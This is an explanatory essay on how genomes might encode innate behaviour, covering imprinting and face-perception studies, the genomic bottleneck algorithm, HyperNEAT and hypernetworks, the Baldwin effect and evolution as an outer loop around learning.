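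Even a strong result of this kind shows only that an animal didn't need the experience the researchers removed. Daniel Lehrman made this criticism of the ethologist Konrad Lorenz in the 1950s. Lorenz regarded a chick's pecking as innate, but Lehrman cited work that traced it to movements the chick made inside the egg. He argued that calling a behaviour innate does nothing to explain how it develops.

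Faces are the hardest case. In a study published in 2008, Yoichi Sugita raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any faces, and then showed them photographs. The monkeys preferred faces to other objects, which Zador cites as a sign of innate mechanisms, and they could tell individual faces apart. After a month of seeing only human or only monkey faces, they were good at distinguishing the kind they had seen and poor at distinguishing the other.

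In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported a different outcome in monkeys raised by carers who wore welding masks. Brain scans showed that the animals had not developed face domains, the patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to anything else. Domains for other categories had formed, and the visual areas had their normal maps of the retina. The monkeys also did not look preferentially at faces, whereas normally raised monkeys did so before their face domains appeared.

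The missing face domains don't contradict Sugita's result, because he tested behaviour and did not scan brains. The lack of a preference for faces does conflict with it, but the studies differ in enough ways that neither simply refutes the other. Arcaro and colleagues proposed that the inherited part is the cortex's map of the retina. Because young monkeys look straight at whatever matters to them, faces repeatedly fall on the same part of the map, and the cortex there comes to specialise in faces.

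Evidence from people blind from birth complicates this explanation. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found in 2020 that when such people felt models of faces with their hands, a patch of cortex responded in about the place where sighted people have a face area. Visual experience can't have caused this. The patch's long-range connections may be part of the reason, and those could be inherited even if nothing resembling a face is.

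### Whether genes can single out a concept

A face produces a typical pattern on the retina, which is in the same place in everyone, but death has no such pattern. Children learn the concept over several years, partly from what adults tell them. Some AI safety researchers conclude that genes can't directly make anyone afraid of death. They assume that the local connections of the cortex start out close to random, and that learning determines which neurons represent which concepts. If so, the neurons that represent death differ from person to person, and the genome can't specify a connection between them and a fear circuit. An engineer who wants an AI to care about trees has the same problem, because nobody knows before training where in the network the concept of a tree will be.

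Under this argument, genes still influence the whole brain, including the parts that learn about death. The argument rules out only an inherited circuit that becomes active whenever a person thinks about a particular concept, such as death, cheating or family. It does not apply to circuits that respond to sights, smells or pain, because the nerves that carry those signals have predictable positions.

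Some evolutionary psychologists reply, correctly, that selection doesn't require the genome to find anything. Mutations alter the brain and selection keeps what works, which is also how the spine evolved. But this doesn't explain how genes could act on a learned concept. Genes can shape a spine because it forms in the same place in every embryo, where those genes are active. Nobody has shown that a learned concept ends up in the same neurons in different people. The face area doesn't show this either, because it contains many neurons whose individual roles could vary.

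Another reply is that a few stored cues could pick out a concept wherever it forms in the brain. To find the neuron for trees, a brain could in principle store some rough images of trees and look for the neuron that responds most strongly to them. For death, the cues might be that it follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. The cues would only have to be good enough to find the concept, not to define it. But severe illness and being unable to act are themselves concepts that a child has to learn, so the genome would first need a way to pick those out. The brain would also need a plausible mechanism for carrying out the search.

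In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, and a part with inherited circuits, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He suggests how an inherited reaction could come to respond to something the cortex has learned, using the example of goslings, which follow whatever suitable object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching.

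In his account, a crude inherited detector in the midbrain responds to anything roughly like a mother. Whenever it fires during those hours, it sends a training signal to a particular group of cells, which also receive input from the learning part of the brain. The signal strengthens whichever of those inputs are active, so the cells come to respond to this goose. After the critical period, the training signal stops and the connections stay as they are. The genome specifies where the trained cells send their output, but it doesn't have to specify which neurons represent the mother, because learning selects those inputs.

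This would explain why goslings also follow boots and boxes, because the crude detector can't tell them from geese. Byrnes presents it as an exercise and says he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply enough to know whether it is right. He also sketches how a child could stop fearing a particular stranger. An inherited circuit triggers fear of any adult, but it stops doing so for this one when the cortex has learned to expect comfort from them.

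Neither example involves anything as abstract as an insult. To explain reactions to things that abstract, Byrnes proposes that people briefly and involuntarily echo what another person seems to feel. The neurons that represent "his stomach hurts" overlap with those for "my stomach hurts", so seeing someone take a punch weakly activates the observer's own reaction. Inherited circuits could respond to that echo, for example with envy when someone else seems happy and the observer isn't. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) adds that the brainstem might direct attention and speed up learning at the right moments. The proposal is still a hypothesis, and nobody has fully traced the circuits involved.

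If this is right, genes can make a concept form reliably, and attach feelings to it, by affecting what a child attends to and finds rewarding. The result then also depends on the surroundings. Goslings that hatch beside a box learn to follow it, and Arcaro's monkeys, which were raised without seeing faces, developed no face domains.

Genetics could provide a sharper test. If a variant affected only how people think about power, for example, that would suggest that genes can act on individual concepts, however indirectly. The region that affects the oldfield mouse's escape tunnel shows that genes can act on one part of a complex behaviour. But a small change in when the mouse stops digging might be enough to produce that tunnel, without any concept of escape.

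## Algorithms that compress a network's weights into a small genome

To test whether a small genome can produce a network with a particular skill, and not just a large regular grid, researchers need a way to turn genomes into networks and a way to search for good genomes. Koulakov, Shuvaev and Zador (2021) released an algorithm that does both, and Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) report the full set of experiments. Older, related algorithms also generate a network's connections instead of listing them.

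### Earlier generators

The most direct way to evolve a neural network is to give it one gene per connection, as the NEAT algorithm does. The genome then grows in proportion to the number of connections, so a large brain would need an impractically large genome. In an indirect encoding, the genome instead holds a rule that produces the connections.

Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009), in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks*, extended NEAT into an indirect encoding called HyperNEAT. It gives each unit a position on a grid and evolves a function that takes the positions of two units and returns the weight of the connection between them:

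w = f(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

If f is a bell curve that peaks where x₁ = x₂, for example, every unit connects most strongly to units in its own column, whether the grid has a hundred units or a million. The function is itself a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), whose units compute functions such as sine waves, which make a pattern repeat, and bell curves, which make it symmetrical. HyperNEAT tries out many CPPNs, keeps the ones whose networks perform best, and mutates and recombines them. Stanley and his co-authors evolved networks with more than eight million connections for a visual discrimination task.

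CPPNs are meant to abstract biological development by describing the pattern that growth would produce, without simulating the growth. *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) describes a later version that also determines where the units go, placing more of them where the CPPN's output varies most.

Gradient descent can replace the evolutionary search. Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, used one network, the hypernetwork, to generate the weights of another, and compared the two to a genotype and a phenotype (an organism's genes and its resulting traits). *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) traces the idea back to 1992, when Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a "slow" network to change the weights of a "fast" one. It writes the training goal as

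min over φ of the average of L( f_θ(x), y ), where θ = g_φ(z)

Here g is the hypernetwork, φ its parameters and z its input, which might identify a layer or a task. The main network f uses the generated weights θ to process an example x, and L measures how far its output is from the right answer y. Training passes the error back through the main network into the hypernetwork and adjusts only φ. Ha and his colleagues came close to the best results of the time on several language and handwriting tasks. In image recognition, their networks performed respectably with fewer trainable parameters than standard ones.

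### How the genomic bottleneck algorithm works

Shuvaev and colleagues also use a pair of networks. The p-network does the task, and the much smaller g-network represents the genome. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, which the researchers compare to the molecular tags on a cell's surface. The g-network takes the labels of two connected neurons and returns the weight between them. Running it on every connected pair generates all the p-network's weights.

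In the simplest experiment, the p-network classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It has 784 input neurons, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, 800 neurons in a middle layer, and 10 output neurons for the digits 0 to 9, with 636,010 weights and thresholds in total. Every neuron has a ten-digit binary label, and the g-network takes the labels of two neurons, so it has 20 inputs. The middle neurons' labels are the numbers 1 to 800 in binary. A pixel's label gives its column and row in a code in which neighbouring positions differ by one digit, so the g-network can easily give similar weights to neighbouring pixels. The researchers built in this useful assumption about images.

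The algorithm repeats the following steps 500 times, starting from a p-network with random weights:

1. Train the p-network briefly on its task, using 10,000 of the 60,000 training images.
2. Train the g-network to predict the p-network's current weights from the neurons' labels.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's predictions.

The g-network learns by imitating the p-network's weights, without receiving images or any direct signal about whether the p-network answered correctly. A standard hypernetwork instead learns from errors on the task. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) contrasts hypernetworks with models that learn to imitate the weights of fully trained networks. The genomic bottleneck algorithm has features of both, because its g-network imitates weights that are still changing.

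The repetition matters because a network trained to the end without constraint might have weights that follow no rule a small g-network could learn. Each short bout of training moves the weights slightly away from what the g-network can produce, and the replacement step pulls them back. Over many rounds, the p-network can settle on weights that both work well and compress well.

Deeper networks needed an adjustment. An untrained g-network fills a nine-layer p-network with weights so poor that its neurons all output zero, and gradient descent then has nothing to work with. The team therefore mixed the two sets of weights at first:

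new weights = a × trained weights + (1 − a) × generated weights, with a = e^(−n/20) in round n

In early rounds, the p-network starts mostly from the trained weights. Their share falls to 37% by round 20 and below 1% by round 100, after which the p-network starts each round almost entirely from what the genome can store.

### What it minimises, and why the genome can be so small

The researchers express their overall goal as a single quantity to minimise:

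J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

G is the genome, and E₀(G) is the p-network's error before any training of its own, so a low E₀ means good innate performance. H(G) is the amount of information in the genome, and the constant λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a smaller genome. In practice, the experiments set the g-network's size and then minimized E₀, using the number of parameters as a stand-in for information. This count leaves out the p-network's layout, which stays fixed, so the genome in these experiments stores weights but not architecture.

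The genome can be small because each neuron's label is short. Binary labels for N neurons need log₂ N digits each, so the g-network, which takes the labels of two neurons as input, needs 2 log₂ N inputs. If its first layer has 30 units, that layer needs 60 log₂ N weights, and the size of the other layers doesn't depend on N. Going from a thousand neurons to a million increases the first layer from about 600 weights to about 1,200, while a full table of connections grows from a million entries to a trillion.

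Shuvaev and colleagues contrast this with the hypernetworks of Ha et al., which they say must store a list of numbers for every neuron, so storage grows at least in proportion to N. Binary labels don't need to be stored because they can be generated by counting up from one. An embryo can't number its cells, but cell division could supply the labels, as it does in the Barabásis' model.

Logarithmic growth is a minimum and may not be enough for every task. A g-network this small, like any short genome, can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible wirings, which may not include a useful one.

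### What the compressed networks could do

The table gives results for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and cars. The CIFAR-10 network has nine convolutional layers, each with its own g-networks. All scores are on test images, and random guessing would score 10%.

| Task | Numbers in the p-network | Numbers in the genome | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
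|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,353 | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 9,378 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

"Before training" here means that the p-network had just received its weights from the g-network. The g-network had already been trained for 500 rounds on the same task, so the p-network was like a newborn animal that has had no practice but whose ancestors have.

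The team shuffled the generated MNIST weights among the connections to check whether the g-network had learned only what range of values the weights should have, which is already known to help a network get started. Accuracy before training dropped to 10%, so the initial accuracy had depended on which connection had which weight. The shuffled network still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights, so the range of values helped too.

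The generated MNIST weights also varied along fewer dimensions than ordinary trained ones. Their main patterns resembled detectors for edges at particular angles, while those in the uncompressed network looked more like individual digits.

The MNIST network compressed much further than the CIFAR-10 network. MNIST is an easier task, and a fully connected network probably has more redundancy to remove than a convolutional one, whose units already share weights. Redundancy is common in artificial networks. Shuvaev and colleagues note that a standard technique can delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy.

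The team then tried reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of right answers. For the Atari game BeamRider, the p-network had 3.3 million parameters and took the screen's pixels as input. Even when its weights were compressed about 3,500-fold into a genome of roughly 900 numbers, it played almost as well before training as a fully trained network. The result for Space Invaders was similar. These games may not be very demanding tests, however, because an ordinary BeamRider network with random weights already scored about half as much as a trained one.

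HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for moving forward and loses some for using force. Its p-network has 6,092 parameters, which the team compressed 4.9-fold, to about 1,200. The cheetah flailed in place with random weights, but with generated weights it ran nearly as well on its first attempt as it ever did.

After thousands of attempts, cheetahs controlled by uncompressed networks typically tumbled along on their heads or flipped over and slid on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. Cheetahs whose networks started from a g-network learned only conventional gaits. The researchers interpret the odd gaits as a kind of overfitting that compression discourages.

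The best of these compression ratios is still only about a hundredth of the 400,000-fold that the cortex would need, according to the figure Koulakov gave the news site The Debrief. The ratio could rise with network size, because the smallest possible genome grows so slowly. But the CIFAR-10 network has over 200 times as many parameters as the cheetah network, and its 92-fold compression is only about 20 times greater. The task and the architecture evidently matter too.

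### A better start without faster learning

The genome gave the CIFAR-10 networks much higher initial accuracy than random networks but did not make them learn faster. When the team lined up each learning curve with the point where a random network reached the same accuracy, the curves were the same from there on.

This bears on the claim that evolution selects inductive biases. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where the team works, Zador suggests that the genome's small capacity may be "a feature, not a bug", because it forces animals to adapt and so helps them learn quickly. On CIFAR-10, however, the compressed genome stored something closer to a finished skill, like the deer mouse's burrowing. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that a better start and faster learning need not occur together, though they expect evolution to favour both.

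They also propose a simple model of why evolution would favour a better start. At each moment, an animal's chance of still being alive falls according to how often it makes mistakes:

p(t + 1) = p(t) [1 − ε(1 − c(t))]

Here c(t) is the share of correct responses and ε is how dangerous a mistake is. If ε is 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time has a 94% chance of surviving ten steps, while one that stays at 10% has a 39% chance. Over several dozen generations, animals with good innate performance take over the population. The model leaves out any benefit of a slow start, and the researchers admit that it can't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

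The team tested in three settings whether a genome could still help with a new task. It did not help in the first, Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothes. A p-network generated from the MNIST genome learned it slightly more slowly than a random network did, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers suspect that MNIST is so simple that a network can master it without learning anything general about images.

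Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers worked better. A randomly initialized network needed about 20 passes through the house-number photographs to learn to classify them, while one initialized with all the trained CIFAR-10 weights needed about one. A network initialized from the compressed genome learned just as fast, although the genome had far fewer parameters.

The team then transferred a few layers at a time and left the others random. When only the first layer was transferred, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of the trained weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. This difference makes sense because early layers usually detect simple features that many images share, while late layers are more specific to the categories they were trained on. The researchers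 see a parallel in animals, whose early visual neurons are similar across species while later stages of vision are more specialised.

The third result came from increasing the cheetah's simulated gravity by 50%. Compressed and uncompressed networks both did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered within several hundred attempts, while the uncompressed ones took much longer. The team's explanation is that the uncompressed networks had to unlearn sliding on the cheetah's back, which doesn't work in higher gravity. The learning curves average four training runs, and the comparison can't show whether compression itself caused the gain or whether any method that prevented odd gaits would have done the same.

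### Where the model departs from evolution

Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is far from biological. They use gradient descent to train both the p-network, which represents learning within a lifetime, and the g-network, which represents evolution. They chose it because it is faster than natural selection, which depends on useful mutations arising.

The g-network also copies what the p-network has learned. This is Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives. Animals can't write what they learn into their DNA. The researchers argue that the result still resembles Darwinian evolution, partly because of the Baldwin effect, the influence of lifetime learning on which genes are selected. But they didn't run the algorithm with mutation and selection alone, so the experiments show that good small genomes exist, but not that natural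 selection could find them.

Other simplifications matter less. Each layer has its own genome, so the algorithm can't reuse one rule across layers. Development involves no randomness, though Lachi and colleagues later added random draws. The learning rule is the same for every genome, although evolution could presumably change how animals learn as well as how their brains start out.

Engineers may want to keep the Lamarckian step, since it saves time. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which Zador co-wrote, proposes training AI systems on a sequence of tasks that roughly follows evolution, from moving around to cooperating, and passing on learned abilities through a genomic bottleneck. The compression is expected to favour general solutions over memorised ones. The proposal is a research plan, and extending the algorithm to larger networks is among the work still to do.

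### Generating the links between modules

Brains contain many copies of similar circuits. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, by Mani Hamidi and colleagues, tests a genome that specifies only how such copies connect to each other. The p-network is recurrent, meaning its signals can loop back, which lets it remember earlier inputs. It has two tasks, both of which involve reading a stream of 0s and 1s. In the first, it reports whether the last n digits contain an odd or an even number of 1s, for every n from 2 to a limit N. In the second, it reports whether the latest digit matches the one n steps earlier.

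A module of 20 to 80 neurons first learns the task for n = 2. When its accuracy passes 98%, the algorithm copies the module, freezes the copy's input and internal connections, and assigns it n = 3. The algorithm then adds another copy for n = 4, and so on. Copying didn't work for the connections from each module to the next, so these have to differ.

Hamidi and colleagues compared two ways of setting these links. The first trains every weight directly. With 80 neurons per module, each link has 80 × 80 = 6,400 weights, so reaching N = 40 takes 38 links and about 243,000 weights. The second trains a g-network with three layers of 16 units, which computes each weight from the indices of the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the module. The g-network's size hardly changes as N grows.

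Their g-network also represents each of the three numbers by ten learned values. The genome must store these values, so it grows in proportion to the size of the module. That is slower than a full table grows, but much faster than the logarithmic growth that fixed binary labels allow.

Both kinds of network solved the tasks. To test their robustness, the team added random noise to the links. Networks with generated links tolerated the noise better when modules had fewer than 60 neurons, and larger modules made both kinds more robust. But the noise had the same absolute size for both kinds, and their weights differ in scale. If the generated weights were larger, the noise would have disturbed them proportionally less, which might explain some of the advantage.

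The generated links were also much simpler. Rebuilding a module's table of generated incoming weights with 90% fidelity took only three to seven basic patterns, whatever the size of the module, while a random table for 80 neurons would need about 40. The links were similar from one module to the next, with an average correlation of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for directly trained ones. A small, smooth generator could hardly have produced anything else, so the more informative result is that links this simple were good enough for the tasks.

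Hamidi and colleagues trained each module's output connections along with the g-network, so their results don't measure innate performance. They also found that some g-networks took much longer than others to start learning, depending on their random starting weights. Like Shuvaev and colleagues, they used gradient descent throughout.

### One generator for a growing brain

The generators described so far produce a network once, in its finished form, but an animal has to behave sensibly while its brain is still growing. In neural developmental programs, another kind of indirect encoding, evolution shapes local rules that add neurons, change their type and connect them as the network grows. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) takes a related approach and reports that grown networks have an 8.4-fold "competence advantage" over randomly wired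 ones. The comparison uses only 65 competent random networks, whose weights were distributed differently from those of the grown networks, and it doesn't include HyperNEAT. Any compact encoding might therefore give the same benefit, with or without growth.

Researchers who use neural developmental programs generally score only the finished network. Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, scored networks at several ages. They used HyperNEAT and gave the CPPN an extra input, developmental time T, which runs from 0 in the youngest network to 1 in the mature one. For each pair of neurons, the CPPN receives their positions, the offsets between them and T, and returns a weight and a second number that determines whether the connection exists. In an earlier study, Sebastian Risi and Kenneth Stanley similarly gave the CPPN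 the length of a walking robot's legs, and the evolved controllers also worked for intermediate lengths not tested during evolution.

Fehrman and colleagues designed two growing networks. One is loosely based on a young zebrafish and grows from 80 to 164 recurrent neurons. The other has an abstract ring shape and grows from 20 to 296. As T increases, neurons appear and change position, the eyes grow, and the neurons respond faster. Each network controls a simulated animal that must either follow a moving pattern, as zebrafish do, or swim towards a light.

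The search evolved populations of 100 CPPNs over 200 generations through mutation, recombination and selection, without gradient descent. It therefore avoids both departures from biology that Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge, though its networks are far smaller than theirs. The team evolved some CPPNs only at T = 0, some only at T = 1, and others at 3, 5 or 15 ages. Every CPPN got 15 trials per generation, regardless of the number of ages. The researchers then tested the evolved CPPNs at 11 ages, most of which had not been used during their evolution.

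The CPPNs that evolved at a single age generally failed at other ages. Some of the simulated animals spun in circles, and others swam away from the light. The CPPNs that evolved at several ages did well across the whole period, and three ages were often enough. Following the pattern was easier to preserve than finding the light.

The connections changed a great deal with age while the behaviour stayed much the same. Some successful networks lost connections as they grew, while others stayed densely connected. Removing the neurons that appear after T = 0 made most of the networks perform worse at some ages, but a few that had evolved at 15 ages performed almost as well without them.

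It isn't clear how much the time input contributed. The CPPNs that worked at every age differed from the others in that they received a changing T and had also evolved at several ages. The neurons' positions also change with age, so a CPPN without T could still generate different weights for young and old networks. In 58 of the 60 runs with several ages, the evolved CPPN had a path from T to at least one output, but the team counted even paths that included a connection with zero weight. Evolving CPPNs at several ages without the time input would show whether they need it.

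Fehrman and colleagues also fixed the timetable of growth in advance and kept the simulated body the same size. Evolution had to find connections that worked throughout that timetable, but it had no influence on when neurons appeared or where they went. The researchers suggest combining their method with neural developmental programs, so that growth and wiring evolve together and every intermediate stage has to function.

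## Evolution as an outer loop around learning

The networks that Fehrman and colleagues evolved did not learn during their simulated lives, and Shuvaev and colleagues' algorithm copied learned weights back into the genome. Animals do learn, but their offspring don't inherit the results. Evolution can still shape learning, because genes affect where learning starts and how it proceeds.

### What an outer loop can set

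An outer loop can set a learner's starting weights, the rule that changes them, the rewards that guide the changes, and how long the changes continue. The starting weights determine innate performance and affect which solution learning is likely to reach. The learning rule determines which connections can change and how much each experience changes them. Rewards define success, so an animal with an inborn taste for sugar can learn to find it in surroundings its ancestors never encountered. The learning period can be brief, as in the few hours when a gosling learns what to follow.

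Faster learning can sometimes make up for missing inherited preferences. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026), simulated newborns inherited preferences among actions, and all 20 populations established themselves, after an average of 2,480 rounds. When the researchers erased the preferences at birth, only 6 of 20 populations established themselves. Raising the newborns' learning rate brought the number back to 20, and the average time fell to 1,610 rounds. Without preferences or any learning, every population died out.

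Zador compares two species to show why evolution would favour innate skill. Species X has 98% of its mature performance at birth, while species Y has 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If both reach the same mature level, X outcompetes Y, because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. But the advantage can reverse if the environment changes within a lifetime and learning lets Y reach a higher mature level than X. A fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, for example, but each individual has to learn where the local groves are.

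### How learning can guide evolution

In 1896 James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that learning within a lifetime influences which genes are selected, an idea now called the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, as far as they knew for the first time.

Their organism has a network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them is any use. Each connection has its own gene with three forms: one makes the connection, one leaves it out, and the third installs a switch that learning can open or close. On each learning trial, the organism sets all its switches at random. If it hits on the useful arrangement, the switches stay as they are. Otherwise it tries again, up to 1,000 times. Its fitness, which determines how likely it is to become a parent, is

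fitness = 1 + 19n / 1,000

where n is the number of trials left when it succeeds. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one that succeeds at once has a fitness of 20.

The simulation starts with 1,000 organisms. Each gene has a 25% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being a switch. An organism can learn the target only if none of its 20 genes is wrong. The chance of that is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.0032, so about 3 of the 1,000 organisms can learn it.

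Most of those three will fail too. They have 13 switches on average, which allow 8,192 settings, and 1,000 random trials find the right one about one time in nine. Allowing for variation in the number of switches, a starting population should contain about 0.6 successful learners on average, so the first success is likely within a few generations.

A population without switches does much worse. Each gene is either right or wrong, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible genomes, and 1,000 random organisms have about a one in a thousand chance of including the right one. Even that organism would probably not pass on its success, because a child that took ten of its twenty genes from an unrelated mate would get all ten right only once in 1,024 times. Hinton and Nowlan's evolutionary search never solved the problem without learning.

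With learning, selection has a slope to climb. The table follows from their fitness formula, for organisms with no wrong genes.

| Genes left to learning | Possible settings | Chance of success in a lifetime | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | 32 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |
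| 0 | 1 | 100% | 20 |

Replacing a switch with the right gene halves the number of settings to search, which raises average fitness. Without learning, an organism with 19 right genes and one wrong one is no fitter than an organism with 20 wrong ones. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, says that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Selection only has to favour the organisms that learn sooner, and no information about what they learned passes into their genes.

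The slope flattens near the top. An organism with five switches is only about 3% less fit than one with none, so selection only weakly favors replacing the last few. In the simulation, wrong genes soon disappeared, but the number of switches fell slowly.

Hinton and Nowlan chose an extreme case on purpose. If arrangements close to the useful one were also useful, evolution could reach it without learning, and they concede that the Baldwin effect would then be of little interest. They also assume that the organism can recognise success, so a reward system has to evolve before the effect can occur. The Baldwin effect doesn't need a genomic bottleneck, since it appears in their simulation even though each connection has its own gene.

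Copying learned changes into the genes would be difficult even if cells had a way to do it, because the organism would have to work out which genetic change would produce the wiring it had learned, after development and learning were both complete. Shuvaev and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem by training the g-network to reproduce the learned weights.

Later studies disagree on whether learning speeds up evolution. *Learning and evolution* (2023) cites about a dozen in which it helped and nearly as many in which it gave no advantage or slowed evolution. The amount of learning is one reason. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, a 1990 paper by Ron Keesing and David Stork, found that an intermediate amount helped most. With too little learning, individuals with promising genes don't improve enough to be selected, and with too much, nearly all individuals succeed, so better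 genes give little advantage.

### Selecting for the ability to learn

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, applied the same idea to networks that learn by gradient descent. They briefly trained each network in a population, then scored it. The best networks became parents, but their children inherited the weights the parents had *before* training, plus random noise. This avoids the Lamarckian step in Shuvaev and colleagues' algorithm. Selection depends on performance after training, so a network can succeed by being easy to train.

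One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Evolution alone and gradient descent alone both produced networks that lasted all 1,000. Networks trained with the combined method lasted 5.3 steps on average, compared with 6.9 for untrained ones. Yet given random positions of the cart and pole, the combined method's networks agreed with the successful networks on whether to push left or right more often than chance would predict.

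The second task was to learn facts about living things. Given "canary" and "can", for example, the network should answer "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Evolution ran for 4,000 generations, with 100 passes through the facts in each lifetime, and the networks' error stayed flat or rose. Midler and Vazquez then trained the evolved networks for longer. The evolved networks passed the target, which corresponds to more than 99% accuracy, after 148 passes. Networks that had not evolved needed 1,597.

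The evolved networks also learned to separate all the categories at about the same time, whereas ordinary networks learn broad distinctions, such as plants from animals, before narrower ones, such as birds from fish. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that evolution had just pushed the network's representations of the items apart, which would make the problem easier for gradient descent.

eLife published the paper in August 2026 with an assessment that called it useful but said it offered "incomplete evidence". The reviewers wanted a comparison with networks that go through repeated short training and random noise but no selection, to show how much selection contributes. They also pointed out that the method closely resembles an existing form of gradient-based meta-learning. One reviewer also objected to the claim of novelty because Midler and Vazquez describe Hinton and Nowlan's simulation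 as passing learned weights to the next generation, when it passes on only the genes, with the switches still unset.

The genotype here is the network's full, uncompressed set of weights. An animal couldn't inherit that much information, so the experiment doesn't show that a small genome can store an ability to learn quickly. The evolved networks were also tested on the task they had evolved for, so their advantage may not extend to other tasks. The 148 passes have a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that the repeated tests started from the same evolved network. If so, the size of the speed-up may depend on a single evolutionary run.

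On CIFAR-10, Shuvaev and colleagues' genomes had the opposite effect, improving initial performance without speeding up learning. This is probably largely because Shuvaev's team looked for genomes that perform well before any learning, while Midler and Vazquez scored networks only after it. An animal has to survive both before and after it learns, so natural selection should reward some mixture of the two.

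### When it is better not to learn

Learning takes time that an animal could spend using what it already knows. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) worked out when learning is worth the time in a simple gambling task.

An agent chooses between two levers T times, and T is its lifetime. One lever always pays 0. The other has an average payoff μ that stays the same throughout a lifetime but differs from one lifetime to the next. Across lifetimes, μ follows a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ, so a larger σₚ means that agents are born into more varied worlds. Each pull of this risky lever also adds random noise with standard deviation σₗ, which makes μ harder to estimate. The agent tries the risky lever n times and then sticks with whichever lever looks better. Its expected total reward is

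−n + (T − n) × E[μ if μ̂ > 0, otherwise 0]

where E is an average over possible worlds and μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after the n trials. The first term is the cost of exploring, since the risky lever loses 1 per pull on average. The second is the benefit of knowing which lever to use for the rest of its life.

Suppose there is no noise, so a single pull reveals μ. If σₚ is 1, the risky lever is better in 16% of worlds, and knowing μ raises the average reward by 0.083 per remaining pull. Exploring is worthwhile if the agent lives for at least 14 pulls. If σₚ is 0.5, the risky lever is better in only 2% of worlds, and the agent would have to live for at least 237 pulls. An agent with a shorter life should always choose the safe lever, even though the risky one will sometimes be better.

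With more noise, the agent needs more pulls to get a reliable estimate. If there is enough noise, it does best not to explore at all, even when the worlds vary a great deal. Variation between lifetimes therefore favours learning only if an animal can learn fast enough to use the result, which qualifies Zador's point about changing environments. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that evolution should hard-code both behaviours that always work and those too complex to learn in the time available.

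They then trained recurrent networks on many such lifetimes. The outer loop adjusted the weights between lifetimes, and within a lifetime a network could learn only through changes in its internal activity. The networks explored roughly as much as the formula predicts. Some learned to explore and then choose, while others always took the safe lever.

Near the boundary between the two strategies, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks in conditions where learning was slightly better, and some still never touched the risky lever. So the same outer loop, given the same range of tasks, can produce different inductive biases.

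The results were similar in a small maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, while the locations of the larger ones changed between lifetimes. Networks trained with short lifetimes went straight to the small reward every time. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium one, and those with the longest searched for the largest. Networks did worse when their lifetime in testing differed from the one in training. Whether a bias towards exploring helps an animal can therefore depend on how long it lives, even in the same surroundings.

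### Whether genes take over what is learned

Hinton and Nowlan's slope should in principle lead towards organisms that no longer need to learn. Conrad Waddington called this kind of process genetic assimilation, in which a trait that first develops in response to the environment later develops without that trigger. Giles Mayley argued in 1996 that learning also works against assimilation. Learning helps selection find good genes, but it hides genetic differences from selection, because animals that learn well can do equally well with different starting points. Assimilation should happen only when learning lowers fitness enough to outweigh this hiding.

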